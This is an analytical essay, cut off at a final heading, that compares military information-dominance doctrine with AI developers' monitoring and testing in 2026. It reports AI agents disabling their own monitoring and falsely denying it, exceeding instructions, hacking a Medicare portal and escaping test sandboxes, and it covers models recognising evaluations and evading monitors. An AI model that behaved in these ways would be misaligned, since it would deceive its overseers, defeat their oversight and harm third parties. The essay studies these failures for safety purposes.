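When Anthropic released its natural language autoencoders, it reported how often their explanations suggested that Claude thought it was being evaluated. The figure was 16% in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. It was under 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic use for training. Claude almost never mentioned this suspicion in the tests, and never did in the destructive-action test.

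In another of the researchers' simulations, which tested whether Claude would resort to blackmail, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about that engineer. In some runs where Claude neither blackmailed the engineer nor wrote anything about a test, the explanations included phrases like "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Good behaviour is much less reassuring to a developer if the model thought the engineer was imaginary, so the researchers had reason to look for such suspicions.

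These explanations are often wrong about details, so the percentages are rough. The low figure for ordinary use rules out an autoencoder that reports tests everywhere, but the autoencoder could still be describing how artificial a text looks, whether or not the model drew any conclusion from that. SWE-bench Verified also measures skill and is so well known that the model may recognise it mostly from memory, which makes the 26% less worrying.

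Nor do the percentages show that recognition changed what Claude did. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *u* of the runs it takes for real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share *a* of the runs, the developer will measure:

measured rate = (1 − *a*) × *u*

When the recognition rate *a* is 16%, the true rate is about 1.2 times the measured one, and at 26% it is about 1.35 times. A developer could tolerate errors of that size. But if *a* rose to 95%, the true rate would be 20 times the measured one.

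The calculation assumes that recognition is unrelated to how tempting a run is. This is doubtful, because scenarios that offer a model a serious chance to do harm tend to be the most contrived. If a tenth of the runs contain a real temptation and the model recognises exactly those, the developer will measure no misbehaviour, even though the average recognition rate is only 10%. It would be more useful to know how often the model recognises the runs in which it might otherwise have misbehaved. Recognition can also make measured misbehaviour too high, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may be more willing to misbehave in it.

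The problem seems to be getting worse with later models. Anthropic found that its recent models increasingly suspected that such scenarios were tests. In November 2026 OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, described more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. That doesn't show that it evades monitors in normal use. But in March OpenAI had defended its own monitor partly on the grounds that its models could not control what they wrote in their chains of thought, and that now looks less certain.

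### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two recent incidents in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring during routine work. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took ordinary instructions as permission to weaken them. One then falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

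OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent continues a task past the point where it should have stopped. It said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The company is trying to make monitoring harder for models to disable and is developing tests for whether models tend to evade it.

None of the three imaginary agents fits these incidents well. If OpenAI's suggestion is right, the agents were treating the monitor as part of the job rather than adapting to it, like a workman who cuts an alarm cable because it runs behind the wall he has been told to remove. The false denial is harder to explain this way. It could be a deliberate lie, or a confident mistake of the kind models often make when they describe their own work. Either way, an overseer who relied on the agent's report would have believed that the monitoring was intact.

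OpenAI found both cases, which counts in its favour. But an agent that weakens the monitoring may also remove the evidence of what it does next, so there could be other cases that OpenAI did not find.

### A model is not an enemy

Unlike an army at war, a language model is not hostile by definition. NATO could not change what Yugoslav officers wanted, whereas an AI developer largely decides how its model will behave and can retrain it when the results are bad. Anthropic has evidence that this works. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the model as the best-aligned the company had trained, "by essentially all available measures".

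There are good reasons to doubt that models will behave like the Yugoslav army. Yugoslav crews looked for gaps in NATO's surveillance because their lives depended on it, and they changed their methods within days. A model's weights change only when its developer trains it. An agent may learn new tricks during a task or from notes it keeps, but it does not otherwise get better at evasion between training runs. A model that is not trying to hide also has no reason to search for gaps. It will use those that training happened to reward, and a developer who finds one has a fair chance of closing it without provoking a countermove.

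The objection is a weaker reason to trust what the overseers see. Developers shape a model by rewarding what they can measure, which is how the second imaginary agent learned to cheat without getting caught. They then judge the result partly with tests that the model may recognise. A high score on "all available measures" is evidence of good behaviour, but weaker evidence when the same measures guided the training. Anthropic warns in the system card that the model's rare misaligned actions can be very concerning, and that its present methods "could easily be inadequate" for significantly more advanced systems.

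Control over training gives a developer one advantage that NATO's analysts lacked. The analysts could only guess which of their routines the Yugoslavs had studied, but a developer can record which monitors and tests have influenced a model's training, directly or through the choice of which version to release, and give more weight to those that had no influence.

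## Predicting behaviour from tests and past success

A monitor that played no part in a model's training can give a fairly reliable record of what the model has done. A developer about to release the model also needs to know what it will do next, often in situations nobody has tried. Dominant battlespace knowledge also included predicting what would happen from what had been observed, and some critics thought those predictions would fail even if the sensors missed nothing.

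### Why full data may not give a forecast

McMaster uses Clausewitz to identify four causes of uncertainty in war that technology does not remove: politics, the psychology of the people involved, the complexity of war, and the way each side reacts to the other.

Politics can change an army's task in the middle of a campaign. In Somalia in 1993, American forces that had come to help end a famine began to hunt a clan leader, Mohammed Farah Aidid. The Clinton administration wanted the commitment to look small and refused its commanders the armoured vehicles they had requested. Sensors in Mogadishu could not have detected that decision in advance. Psychology is no easier to predict. Clausewitz wrote that before the first clash a general can only guess whether the shock will strengthen the enemy's resolve or break it. Complexity also makes accidents possible. In Afghanistan, an American bomb hit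 American and allied troops because the coordinates were wrong.

Even a planner with excellent information can find it hard to predict how other people will react. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American planners needed to know whether Iraqi officers would obey an order to use chemical weapons, whether they would blow up the bridges over the Euphrates, and whether the people of Baghdad would welcome foreign troops. Many of those people had probably not decided yet, and their decisions would depend partly on what the Americans did, so even a complete record of Iraq on the eve of the war would not have contained the answers.

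In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (2004), Watts, a retired Air Force officer who had flown combat missions over North Vietnam, reached a similar conclusion through a different argument. He found eight sources of friction in Clausewitz, from danger to bad luck, and traced them to three more basic ones: people have physical and mental limits, the knowledge that matters in a war is scattered among many people and over time, and small causes sometimes have large effects (nonlinearity).

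His case falls short of a proof because it relies on parallels with economics and biology, and he grants that analogies alone are never decisive. He also has no agreed measure of friction, so his claim that it was about as large in 1991 as in 1940 depends on rough comparisons, such as how quickly each side could make decisions. Critics also object that a concept covering fear, bad weather and poor strategy is too broad to explain much. The three roots are more precise, and we can ask whether each one applies to AI.

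### Which causes apply to AI

Fear and exhaustion matter in war because the combatants are human. Watts describes tired American commanders starting to lose control of events near the end of the 100-hour ground offensive in 1991, and notes that a historian had found much the same four-day limit among Confederate soldiers in the American Civil War. A language model does not tire or fear death, although the people who review its alerts do get tired. Models can still show something that looks like fatigue. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's models became worse at remembering their instructions during long tasks. OpenAI then trained a model to remember them, and it behaved well for longer. Watts thought the human limits would last as long as human beings did, so developers are much better off than generals in this respect.

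Watts took the idea of scattered knowledge from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners can never collect all the information an economy uses, because some of it doesn't exist until somebody faces a particular choice. Some of it is tacit, like an aircrew's sense of how its members will react in a crisis. Tacit knowledge is less of an obstacle with AI. A model's know-how is hard to read, but it is all in one set of weights, and a developer can use it at any time by running the model.

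Behaviour is still hard to predict when it depends on things that have not happened yet. After the Gulf War, analysts argued about whether the coalition had destroyed enough of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, to stop Iraq threatening its neighbours. They could not settle this until October 1994, when Iraq sent surviving Guard units towards Kuwait again. Similarly, the requests, files and conflicting instructions that an AI agent will meet next year do not exist yet. Politics also makes prediction harder, because a model's users and attackers will want things from it that no tester thought of.

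Nonlinear effects need no people at all. Watts illustrates them with a formula that turns each number in a series into the next:

*x*ₙ₊₁ = *k* × *x*ₙ × (1 − *x*ₙ)

If *k* is 2.5, two series that start at 0.3 and 0.3001 both settle at 0.6. If *k* is 4, the two series are still close after five steps, at 0.088 and 0.086, but after twelve steps they are at 0.55 and 0.15. Measuring the starting number ten times more precisely delays this divergence by only three or four steps.

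Three researchers at RAND, whose work Watts describes, found similar behaviour in a simple computer model of a battle. When the Blue side started with 500 troops, Red could win with as few as 884 and lose with as many as 1,623, and the winner changed back and forth between those numbers. The cause was a rule that let each side call for reinforcements according to how the battle was going. When the researchers fixed the reinforcements in advance, the erratic results generally disappeared. They were careful not to claim that real battles work this way.

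An agent's work is circular in the same way, because each command's result affects the next command. OpenAI cautions that when it replays a task in which a model misbehaved, the model may not misbehave in the same way, partly because of randomness and partly because the company cannot rebuild the original setting exactly. This makes a single long run hard to forecast, though it does not show that agents are chaotic in the mathematical sense.

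The average of many runs is easier to forecast than the result of a single run. We can estimate from past records how often it will rain in London in April, but not whether it will rain there on 9 April next year. Watts, following Hayek, accepts "pattern predictions" of this kind. A developer who repeats one test many times can likewise forecast how often a model will misbehave, as long as real use resembles the test. When such forecasts fail, it is usually because real use differs from the test.

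### Desert Storm as evidence

Experts failed to forecast the outcome of Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq that did most to persuade people of the military doctrine. The war killed 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Biddle (1996) notes in *Victory Misunderstood* that the best published forecast of casualties was about three times too high and most were more than ten times too high. Some official projections were reportedly off by a factor of more than 200. Defence planners then made this surprising result their yardstick for future wars.

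They had a clear warning against doing so. According to McMaster, the Gulf War Air Power Survey, an independent study commissioned by the US Air Force, concluded that conditions had been ideal for an air campaign because the coalition controlled the sky, the land was desert, and the enemy was a conventional army that depended on vehicles. The survey described hopes for such conditions again as unrealistic and explicitly cautioned against drawing conclusions from this war about the nature of war in general. Even in ideal conditions, poor information had limited what the aircraft achieved. According to Watts, who worked on the survey, by the last days of the war the coalition had identified fewer than half of the sites in Iraq's nuclear programme.

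The bombing also did less damage than people believed at the time. Iraqi deception helped inflate the coalition's count of destroyed vehicles. McMaster puts the number of Iraqi tanks that survived the air campaign at over 1,750, and Biddle at about 2,000. On average the Iraqis had lost 48% of their tanks, but the Republican Guard had lost less than 24%. Conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers, while Guard units moved into new positions and fought. Biddle conservatively estimates that the Iraqi units that resisted had 600 tanks between them, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944.

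Biddle concludes that so few coalition soldiers died because new technology and Iraqi mistakes multiplied each other's effects. Bombing alone doesn't explain the low losses, because many Iraqis were still left to fight. Better tanks alone don't either, because the US Marines lost fewer tanks than the Army, even though most of theirs were a 1960s model without the Army's heat-sensing sights or new armour. Iraqi incompetence is also not enough, since other armies had fought just as badly without losing so one-sidedly. In the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February, nine American tanks and twelve lighter armoured vehicles advanced through a sandstorm and destroyed 69 Iraqi armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. Their commander, Captain McMaster, wrote the critique of information dominance twelve years later.

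An invented example shows how such an interaction can mislead a forecaster. The table gives attackers killed per 1,000, and only the 0.3 figure resembles the real result.

| | Skilled enemy | Enemy who makes many mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Older equipment | 10 | 8 |
| New equipment | 8 | 0.3 |

Someone who has seen the new equipment used only against an unskilled enemy may credit it with the whole improvement and expect 0.3 deaths per 1,000 in the next war, but the rate against a skilled enemy would be 8 per 1,000.

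Watts (1996), in *Doctrine, Technology, and War*, offers a different explanation from Biddle's and gives the air campaign most of the credit for the victory. This argument has some merit, because intact tanks are of little use to an army that cannot move them, and in late January coalition aircraft had stopped at least two Iraqi brigades that tried to move at night. But the Guard still moved into its blocking positions a month later. The dispute matters less for forecasting than for history, because on either account the coalition had not shown what it could do against an enemy with good air defences, skilled crews and plenty of cover.

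Success may also change the conditions that produced it. Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence during the war, expected possible enemies to study it as diligently as the Americans did, according to a quotation in Air & Space Forces Magazine. In *Thinking clearly about the future of warfare*, McMaster (2015) looked back on Afghanistan and Iraq and blamed planners for projecting events in a straight line without accounting for how their enemies would adapt.

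### Millennium Challenge 2002

A good exercise could have provided the missing test against a capable enemy. In 1998 the secretary of defence told US Joint Forces Command to develop and test ideas for future war. In the summer of 2002 the command held Millennium Challenge, which combined computer simulation with live troops. The command called it the largest and most complex military experiment in history.

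The exercise was intended to test two related concepts. "Rapid decisive operations" meant that American forces would arrive quickly and win before the enemy could respond. "Effects-based operations" meant that commanders would choose each strike for its effect on the enemy as a whole system. Both required analysing the enemy so thoroughly that commanders could foresee even the indirect consequences of their actions.

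Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the enemy, an imaginary state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger, which left the Americans little to intercept. He attacked first, with missiles and small boats, and sank more than a dozen American ships in the simulation. The organisers restored the ships and carried on. By Van Riper's account, they also made him switch on air-defence radars so that the Americans could destroy them, and forbade him to shoot at aircraft bringing in troops. McMaster says the exercise director changed Van Riper's plan for using his forces, and that Van Riper gave up his command in frustration. Another senior officer called the exercise "almost entirely scripted to ensure a Blue [American] win".

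The organisers had a reasonable defence for restarting. General Peter Pace, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued that if the American side had stayed dead after the opening attack, everyone would have wasted the remaining days. Thousands of real troops had also come to practise tasks unrelated to the sunken ships. McMaster accepts that every exercise mixes scripted events with free play.

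This justifies the restart but not the restrictions or the verdict that followed. The first result of a trial still counts even if the trial has to be run again. In December 2002, Joint Forces Command reported to Congress that recent experiments had shown an opportunity to replace force "based on uncertainty" with more precise action "based on knowledge". Scripting an enemy has much the same effect as fixing the reinforcements in RAND's computer model, because it removes the decisions that make a battle hard to predict. Joint Forces Command could therefore show that its concepts worked against an enemy who did what its analysts expected. It had also written the concepts it was testing, and the exercise director supervised the people who wrote them.

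Other exercises avoided the problem by ending before the enemy had time to adapt. In the Air Force's Global Engagement VI and the Army's Vigilant Warriors, play stopped before the American side had reached its strategic objectives, on the assumption that a good start meant a quick victory.

Even a good exercise helps only if officials act on its results. In September 1964 the Pentagon used a war game, SIGMA II, to test whether a gradual increase in bombing would persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. In the game, bombing achieved little, because the insurgents needed few supplies and North Vietnam's economy was mostly farming. The American players eventually sent large numbers of ground troops, as the United States soon did in reality. The result had no effect on policy, and some planners who agreed with it kept quiet because their superiors did not want to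 hear it. Officials have sometimes taken an unfavourable result more seriously, as they did after a Pentagon war game in 2020.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

In 2026 OpenAI had a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. The model was best known for disproving the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave its staff limited use of the model, under monitoring, and soon saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had not captured.

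Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the public benchmark it was working on came with instructions to post results publicly. After about an hour, the model found a way to post publicly. In another case, each of the model's steps could look acceptable by itself, but together they led to something nobody would have approved.

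The older models had a good record both because the restrictions kept them in and because they gave up easily. While both were true, testers could not tell how well the restrictions would hold against a model that persisted, just as nobody could tell from the coalition's success in Desert Storm in 1991 how its new equipment would do against a skilled enemy.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes:

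- It turned the incidents into new tests, which resembled real use more closely than the old ones.
- It trained the model to keep hold of its instructions during long tasks and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
- It built a monitor that follows the whole course of a task instead of judging one action at a time, and that can pause the model and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

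OpenAI found that improving a model's results on the new tests also made it behave more safely in real use. This is the most important finding OpenAI reports, because it is direct evidence that the tests predict real behaviour. Joint Forces Command offered Congress no comparable evidence. But OpenAI gave no figures, so it is hard to say how well the tests predict behaviour.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model started a second session with fewer restrictions than the job needed. In another, it noticed that a resource had disappeared and began looking around other machines without a good reason, including some that belonged to other employees, which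 it failed to enter. It also issued a command to kill every process it could on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. The damage would have been confined to one machine, so the rating may be fair, but the timeout prevented that damage, rather than any restraint by the model.

Replaying known failures mainly shows whether the new safeguards would have caught them. It shows much less about failures nobody has seen yet, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real work. Real use is stronger evidence. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, but it did not say how many sessions this covered. If *n* independent sessions pass without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. After 1,000 clean sessions that is 0.3%, or 3,000 incidents in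 a million sessions. The formula also assumes that someone would have noticed any incident and that later sessions will resemble the earlier ones. In October OpenAI disclosed the two cases in which agents had weakened its monitoring, so new kinds of failure did keep appearing.

When the model surprised OpenAI, the company stopped, treated the surprise as evidence against its tests, and changed both the tests and the model. The organisers of Millennium Challenge largely failed to do this. OpenAI had much the same conflict of interest as Joint Forces Command, because it builds and tests its own models and reports the results, but it still published the failure.

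Armed forces have often learned that a forecast was wrong only after heavy losses. In the 1930s American air officers taught that well-flown bombers could reach their targets by day without fighter escorts. The first American raid from Britain, in August 1942, hardly tested this, because more than 100 British fighters escorted twelve bombers to Rouen. Two months later General Ira Eaker, who commanded the bombers, was "absolutely convinced" that 300 of them could attack any target in Germany with losses below 4%. In October 1943 he had enough aircraft to try. Over six raids he lost 9.8% of the bombers sent, and 1,651 airmen went missing. At a loss rate of 4% a raid, a crew has about a 36% chance of surviving 25 raids, while at 9.8% it has less than an 8% chance. The Americans gave up deep daylight raids until long-range escorts were available.

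Limited deployment can find such errors with much less effort, provided that the first failures are small and somebody sees them. OpenAI's model did no obvious harm when it published a better way of training a small language model. The company quickly closed the post, but several other people working on the benchmark had already read it and used the method in their own entries. If the model had published something dangerous, the company would have closed the post too late.

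## Acting on warnings and giving up other protection

Good information prevents harm only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. It can also do harm if people rely on it so heavily that they give up the protection they would need without it.

### Friendly helicopters on the screen

In April 1994, two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq. The crew of the AWACS aircraft on duty had known about the helicopters for an hour. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a US Army officer who studied organisations, traces how that knowledge got lost inside that aircraft.

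The helicopter pilots had radioed the plane as they entered the no-fly zone, and a controller had marked them as friendly on his screen. He handled aircraft on their way to the zone, and a colleague handled those inside it. He never handed the helicopters over, so they stayed on his radio frequency, while the fighters later talked to his colleague on a different one. When the helicopters flew among mountains, the radar lost them and the crew dropped the friendly label. One officer sent an arrow to a supervisor's screen to ask about the missing aircraft. The supervisor did not respond, and the arrow disappeared after a minute.

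The lead fighter pilot then reported a contact on his radar. The controller replied that his screen showed nothing there. Three minutes later the pilot called again, and the controller said he now had something there too. By then the AWACS screens showed signals from the helicopters' transponders, which aircraft carry to identify themselves, but nobody on board suggested that the contacts might be American. The fighters' own electronic check failed, partly because the helicopters were sending the code for aircraft outside the zone. The lead pilot flew past to look, mistook the Black Hawks for Soviet-built Hinds and said so over the radio. His wingman reported seeing two helicopters, and the leader took this as confirmation that they were Hinds.

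Snook found no single blunder big enough to explain the deaths. Over three years without a serious accident, each group had drifted from the written rules towards habits that suited its own work. The fighter pilots expected to enter the zone before any other friendly aircraft each day, as the rules required, but Army helicopters often went in first. Several people on the AWACS could have spoken up, but each could assume that the helicopters were someone else's responsibility. A better radar might have kept the label on the screen, but it would still have been unclear whose job it was to warn the fighters.

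### The bridge near Karbala

On 2 April 2003 Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone's armoured battalion seized a bridge over the Euphrates near Karbala, on the main American route to Baghdad. David Talbot's *How Technology Failed in Iraq* (2004), an article in MIT's *Technology Review*, reports that Marcone had almost no information about its defenders. That evening he received one warning, based on an intercepted message, that a single Iraqi brigade was coming from the airport. Three brigades attacked during the night, from different directions. Talbot puts the Iraqi force at 25 to 30 tanks, 70 to 80 armoured personnel carriers and between 5,000 and 10,000 soldiers. Marcone had about 1,000 soldiers, 30 tanks and 14 Bradley fighting vehicles.

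People often overestimate the size of a force that attacks them in the dark, but even half that number would have been a lot to miss. It is less clear whether anyone had the information and, if so, where it stopped. Marcone conceded that somebody above him might have known. According to Talbot's summary of their findings, RAND researchers concluded that headquarters at division level and above had a good picture of the enemy, while units at the front had very little. Fast-moving units moved out of range of their communications relays. Some had to halt to download intelligence about enemy positions, and in three cases Iraqis attacked them while they waited.

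Network-centric warfare depended on front-line units sharing a picture of the battlefield, but that picture was worst at the front. Marcone's battalion held the bridge anyway, because it had heavy tanks, well-trained crews, and air and artillery support.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and news of it took three months to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

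The agent was for OpenAI's internal use, lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, and had the task of researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it reached both public and non-public files there. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

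| What happened | Date in 2026, Australian time | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 or fewer |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency's security staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |
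| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | 92 |

OpenAI must have had a record of the run all along, because it found the breach by searching billions of old training and evaluation runs. The search explains the delay until August, but not why OpenAI then waited another 29 days to tell the agency. When it did, it wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, where the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, IT Pro, 2026).

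OpenAI may have wanted to check its facts before accusing its own agent of hacking a government, but the agency confirmed the vulnerability within five days of the email, even with a weekend in between. Until then, anyone else who found the vulnerability could have used it. A better monitor would have shortened only the first delay.

### Reviewing afterwards or blocking beforehand

OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reads a session only after it has ended. The company said in March 2026 that the more severe cases then reach people within 30 minutes. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a two-hour session, a person may not hear of it until more than two hours later. That is soon enough to undo a bad change to a program, but too late if the agent has posted a secret file on the internet.

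A system that checks each action before it runs can prevent the action, but it has to decide quickly, without seeing what the agent does next. Its false alarms also do more harm because they interrupt legitimate work, while those in after-the-fact review waste only the reviewers' time. If the interruptions are frequent, staff will soon look for a way to switch the system off.

Anthropic moved towards blocking escape attempts after three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. It reported the incidents on 30 July. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, which is normal in such tests, and an outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on one layer of defence,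 the configuration of the environment, and had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For training, it modified the classifier so that models would not learn to evade it.

The transcripts had contained warnings. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar quotes the company's description of one run. The model, Claude Mythos 5, recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A monitor that could halt the run might have done so on the basis of that reasoning alone. Anthropic started reviewing its evaluation transcripts only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

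According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic's original search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed another set from runs that also had internet access. A fourth incident, from January, turned up in that set in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring, but it came about eight months after the first incident.

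A warning can also reach the right person on time and still be ignored. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faulty training tasks, such as ones a model can pass only by cheating. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flagged tasks as false alarms, so models kept training on them. The mistake is understandable, because people who see many false alarms come to expect them. Anthropic is making flags harder to dismiss, which should help as long as reviewers have time to examine them properly.

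### Knowledge in place of armour

Marcone's tanks weighed nearly 70 tons each. When he fought at the bridge, the US Army was already designing much lighter vehicles to replace them, in a programme called Future Combat Systems. World Politics Review lists the programme among the projects that were to make up the "system of systems".

The programme began because heavy units took weeks to reach a distant war. In 1999 General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, wanted a brigade to be able to arrive anywhere within 96 hours. A vehicle could weigh only about 20 tons if it was to travel in the C-130, the Air Force's standard transport plane, and nobody knew how to give a 20-ton vehicle the protection of a tank. The Army planned to compensate with information from drones, ground sensors and a shared network, which would let crews "see first, understand first, act first and finish decisively"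 and so destroy the enemy before it got close enough to shoot.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much knowledge this requires. Suppose a tank crew survives 90% of the occasions when an enemy surprises it, and a light vehicle's crew survives 30%. The light vehicle's crew is then seven times as likely to be killed when surprised, so it has to be surprised one seventh as often to be equally safe. If the enemy gets the first shot in 35% of a tank unit's encounters, the new sensors must cut that to 5% for a light unit. Any large loss of armour requires a comparably large gain in knowledge, and the gain has to hold in cities, forests and bad weather as well as in the desert.

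In Iraq, insurgents killed crews with bombs buried beside the road, often with no enemy in sight for a sensor to find. The designers added armour until the vehicles weighed close to 30 tons, too heavy for the planes that were supposed to carry them. The estimated cost of the whole programme rose from about $92 billion to some $160 billion. In April 2009 Robert Gates, the secretary of defence, announced that he would cancel the vehicles. He objected that the design relied partly on "greater informational awareness" to "compensate for less armor". The Pentagon ended the programme that June, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion.

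RAND's study for the Army, *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), found that the Army set ambitious requirements before it knew whether the technology could meet them. It also did too little to test the ideas behind the design, including how much its units would know about the enemy. But RAND criticised the programme's management too, citing shifting requirements and the difficulty of developing so many systems at once. Bad management can end a programme even when its central idea is sound, so the cancellation alone doesn't prove that information can't replace armour. The roadside bombs are better evidence, because they killed people in situations the designers had assumed would not arise.

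The Pentagon held on to the idea after the vehicles were gone. In October 2020 it used a war game to test a new concept for fighting China or Russia. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said afterwards that the concept had "failed miserably" and that the team playing the enemy "ran rings around" the Americans. According to *Confronting Chaos* (Dougherty 2021), the concept had assumed that US forces would have the information dominance they had in 1991.

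Some defence thinkers dismissed this because American teams lose war games all the time. Dougherty, who helped write the US defence strategy of 2018, thought it mattered a good deal because the concept was supposed to guide how all the services planned and what they bought. He argued that information systems had become the greatest American weakness in such a war, since China and Russia had watched the United States come to depend on them and had prepared to attack them early. A force protected mainly by its network loses that protection as soon as the enemy breaks the network, whereas a tank still has its armour when the satellite link goes down.

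### What Anthropic's case for low risk rests on

Whether AI developers make the same trade depends on what other protection they would have if their monitoring failed. Anthropic has published enough about its reasoning in 2026 for outsiders to try to answer this.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company's own staff were using heavily as an agent. Anthropic reasons that the model would have to attempt something harmful and also succeed:

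P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success, if attempted)

It estimates the first factor by assessing the model's alignment and the second by assessing its monitoring and security. It judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Under this division, monitoring supports only part of the second factor, but in practice it also supports much of the first. Anthropic's confidence that the model will not attempt serious harm comes largely from watching the model and its predecessors. The table sorts the main grounds by whether they would still hold if observation seriously failed.

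| Ground for the low rating | If overseers saw much less than they think |
|---|---|
| Earlier models showed no sign of dangerous hidden goals | Mostly fails |
| Monitors found no such goals during training | Fails |
| The model is poor at hiding what it does | Helps only if someone is watching |
| Training tasks do not reward the model for seeking power | Largely survives, since reviewers can inspect the tasks themselves |
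| Sandboxes (sealed computing environments), protection of the model's weights and automatic blocks | Largely survives |

The third row matters a great deal because Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview might be able to do everything its threat scenarios require, if nobody monitored the model and it could fail and try again. The company therefore makes little use of the argument that the model isn't clever enough, and relies instead on the model being unable to do these things secretly and reliably.

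Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a longer argument in eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", such as reasoning about a plan without writing any of it down. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. If a model did have an undetected dangerous goal that showed up across many situations, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the reassurance about that case comes from the belief that no such goal exists.

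Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but allowed that it could be wrong. The Pentagon was never this cautious about its term "near-perfect", although neither "low" nor "near-perfect" comes with a number that later events could contradict.

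Outsiders have had little chance to check the argument. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the relevant part of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, which means they did not review the systems it describes. They also explain that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

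### What the company says its monitors miss

Anthropic is unusually frank about the weaknesses of its monitoring. In April it wrote that reading a model's reasoning is not in general a reliable way to tell whether the model is attempting something harmful. It tested an important part of its training monitor on realistic examples of cheating, and the monitor reliably caught about 90% of them. It then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had caught. With a single attempt, Mythos Preview never got the monitor's rating of an example below the level that would count as a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts and a view of the monitor's reasoning, it succeeded on about 40% of the examples. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against the monitor.

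In a different test, SHADE-Arena, a model must complete a secret task alongside an ordinary one without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when it wrote a long chain of thought, whereas earlier models had almost never succeeded. A technical error had also exposed the model's chain of thought to the programs that score training in about 8% of episodes. This may have taught the model something about concealment, but Anthropic does not know how much.

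By August the company had two monitors checking its staff's use of Claude. One read most of the text that models produced in common agent software. The other also read the prompts, but covered only a quarter of the potentially serious actions in the most common coding tools and 0.2% of other traffic in which models used tools. A second stage cut the false alarms by a factor of about 185, though in two of the company's tests it also discarded most of the real cases. After this filtering, researchers read around 50 cases a week.

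Anthropic adds that a model that understands its situation well could in principle predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. It left the details out of the public version so that future models will not learn them from the internet. Its current models did not name these weaknesses when it asked them to guess. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new holes, none as bad as the ones Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz first read this as good news, then changed his mind because the worst known holes were ones Anthropic had already found and not yet closed.

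### Whether Anthropic has made the Army's trade

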